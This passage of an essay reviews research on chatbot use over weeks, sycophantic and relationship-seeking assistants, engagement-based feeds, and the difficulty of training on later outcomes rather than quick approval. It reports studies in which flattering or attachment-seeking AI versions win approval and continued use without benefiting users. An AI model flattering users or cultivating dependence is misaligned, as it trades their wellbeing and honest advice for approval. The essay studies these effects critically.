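where r_max and r_min are the values of the best and worst possible days. This is a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest difference that could exist. With γ = 0.9, a rating after two weeks leaves up to 21% of that difference unseen, but with γ = 0.99 it leaves up to 86%. Two weeks may be plenty for judging a restaurant recommendation and far too short for advice about leaving a partner.

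### Weeks of conversation

Trials of prolonged chatbot use measure, rather than simulate, how people fare over time. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people. The researchers varied whether participants used text or voice and what instructions they received. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot, according to MIT's paper on the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025).

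According to the summary in *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a paper on AI companions, heavier users did worse on all four outcomes. But participants chose how long to talk, so the trial did not randomise heavy use, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Among people with similar amounts of use, voice was associated with better well-being, but if voice changes how much people talk, this comparison leaves out part of its effect.

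Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the assistant's manner more precisely in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a Llama model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to relationship-seeking (joking, simulating emotion and taking a personal interest in the user). For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

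In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People did not find these versions more helpful, and after a month their emotional and social health was no better. But they were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. A company that trained on first-session ratings would therefore overestimate how much people will keep enjoying this style. Training on users' wish to continue would reward the style despite no measured benefit.

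The study classifies 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence, because they came to like the assistant less over the month but felt sadder about leaving it. That share means little by itself, since the classification depends on whether each of two measures rose or fell, and random variation alone could put about a quarter of people in this group. The comparison between versions of the assistant is more informative. The relationship-seeking versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people. However, sadness about leaving the assistant is not a disorder, and it rose mainly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access.

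People can follow an AI's advice without it improving their well-being. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o once for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. Because everyone talked to an AI, the trial cannot show whether either group did better than people who talked to nobody. Well-being after two to three weeks is also a narrow measure of advice, since good advice, such as seeing a doctor about a lump, may be frightening to follow.

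Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested flattery directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. The AI users discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people.

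That difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, and the researchers had chosen dilemmas in which uncritical support could do harm. The ratings are more striking because they did not fade, whereas ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had, and users felt more understood over time. Researchers who asked the same question three weeks later would therefore detect a manner that people tire of, but would miss flattery that they still enjoy.

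In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Participants found the chatbot more useful and felt closer to it with each session, whether or not it had personal information about them. They also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, except those whose chatbot drew on a survey they had filled in beforehand. Every group used a chatbot, so this change could come partly from spending a week thinking about difficult relationships.

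### What users do and what they say they want

Social media companies faced a similar choice of signals before chatbots became common. Twitter, now X, ranked posts by how likely users were to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared this feed with a list of the latest posts from accounts a user followed. They collected the top ten tweets from each feed for 806 users and asked them about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it. Users answered on the spot, so the study compares their answers with their behaviour but doesn't test whether those answers would change later.

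The engagement-based feed selected tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship and more hostility towards the user's political opponents (both 0.24) than the latest tweets did. Users wanted its tweets slightly more overall (0.06), but they wanted its political tweets less (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets, a measure of use would have favoured the feed that users said they wanted less.

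The researchers then re-ranked each user's tweets by the user's own answers. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one. But it was less partisan almost entirely because the re-ranking dropped tweets from the other political side, and it contained about as much hostility towards that side as the engagement-based feed. The effect might be smaller with a larger pool of tweets, since there were only about 20 per user and the engagement algorithm had selected half of them.

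An assistant could go wrong in the same way if it learned from users' responses to the question "Do you want more answers like this?" It might give them fewer needlessly irritating answers, but also fewer that disagree with them for good reason.

### Why people come back

A company can measure retention for every user without asking them anything. Retention indicates benefit most reliably when people make a fresh choice each time, as when a programmer starts a new project and picks the same tool again. But people also return because a problem is still unsolved, because opening the app has become a habit, or because they feel they cannot cope without it. And if an assistant settles a tenant's dispute in one answer, the tenant may not need it again for a year.

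Meta found that users who leave hearts are more likely to return, but the finding doesn't separate these reasons. In the trial of relationship-seeking versions, people's sadness at the end of conversations predicted their wish for AI companionship, which suggests that attachment can raise demand even when health does not improve. People stated this wish, but the researchers did not track whether they went on to use such products.

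*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and at a follow-up four weeks later, the word games proved more habit-forming than the companion. This result counts against treating all companion use as addictive. It also shows that return visits are a poor measure of how much a product helps its users, since few people would say that the word games did more for their players.

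People sometimes keep using a product to object to it. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026) suggests that some X users reply to posts that clash with their values, and that the algorithm then shows them more of those posts. The study did not test this explanation causally. Similarly, in the logs of Google's coding assistant, conversations with a negative tone ran longer than the others.

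### The cost of waiting

Later ratings are hard to collect mainly because few people give them. Suppose about half of users say that an assistant's advice worked out. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point between two versions, a company needs about 39,000 replies for each. If 5% of users answer a message sent a month later, the company must contact 780,000 people per version. Sending more invitations would not make the replies representative if the people whose advice went badly are the ones who ignore them.

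Even the present-day surveys in Phang and colleagues' study had this problem. Users of ChatGPT's voice feature chose whether to fill in a pop-up questionnaire about their experience of ChatGPT. The questionnaire appeared only on the website, although the voice feature was first available on phones.

Research trials keep more of their participants, but they use payments and reminders to do so. About 10% of the people who started the five-day DeepMind study dropped out, as did 16% of those assigned to an AI in the three-week trial of flattery, despite hourly pay and bonuses. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), researchers asked students to use a well-being app at least two days a week. The share who opened it fell from 96% in the first two weeks to 76% in the last two. A seven-week nutrition study with 81 people, *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), used weekly vouchers, morning checks, afternoon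 reminders and evening nudges. Such measures keep the data complete, but they make it impossible to tell who would have come back without them.

The hardest problem is connecting an outcome to a particular answer. By the time the landlord pays, the tenant may have asked the assistant a dozen questions, talked to a friend and read a tenants' website. People's own accounts of what helped are also unreliable. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people who had followed the AI's advice later rated how much better it made them feel about one point out of five higher than those who hadn't. The gap was the same for advice about hobbies as for advice about serious problems, so the higher ratings may have reflected satisfaction at having done something, or the optimism of people who take advice.

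If a company randomly assigns users to two versions of an assistant and one group is better off after a month, it can attribute the difference to the version without knowing which answers caused it. Later outcomes are therefore better suited to deciding which version to release than to training on individual answers. They also take a long time to measure. A company that runs one four-week test after another can make 13 comparisons a year, while Cursor can release several new versions of Composer in a day.

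### Present wishes and later judgement

Giving less weight to quick approval means users will sometimes get less of what they ask for, which critics can fairly call paternalistic. Adults may prefer an agreeable assistant, and a company that claims to know their deeper interests may be imposing its own taste. In a further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of an AI without being told which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, so many of them seem to have known what they were choosing.

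The researchers conclude that letting users pick a style will not solve the problem. That follows only if choosing flattery is a mistake, and some people might accept social satisfaction 0.19 points lower in exchange for feeling understood. Participants did not know about this difference when they chose, so telling them first, which the researchers suggest as a next step, would be a fairer test of what they want. Respecting users' preferences also counts against making flattery the default, because the other 45.4% preferred something else.

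Hindsight ratings largely avoid the charge of paternalism when users learn new facts and judge for themselves. Buyers in the shopping study learned what they had bought, and many changed their minds without being told that they should want something other than 3D films or a low price. Claude users who regretted sending messages it had written made the same kind of judgement when they gave low ratings.

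A later judgement has less authority if the assistant has changed what the person wants. Someone who has spent a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot may sincerely endorse having an AI companion, just as Bob in the formal model endorses conspiracy theories after he is converted to them. A company could instead ask people in advance what they want, such as whether they would like blunt comments on a business plan, and judge the assistant against their answers. But this would hold people to wishes they may since have outgrown.

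Some improvements don't require overriding users' preferences. Milli and colleagues tried a version of their re-ranked feed that used hostility only to break ties, choosing the less hostile of two tweets that a user wanted equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more tweets from their own side. An assistant could likewise give the more accurate of two answers that a user would like equally well.
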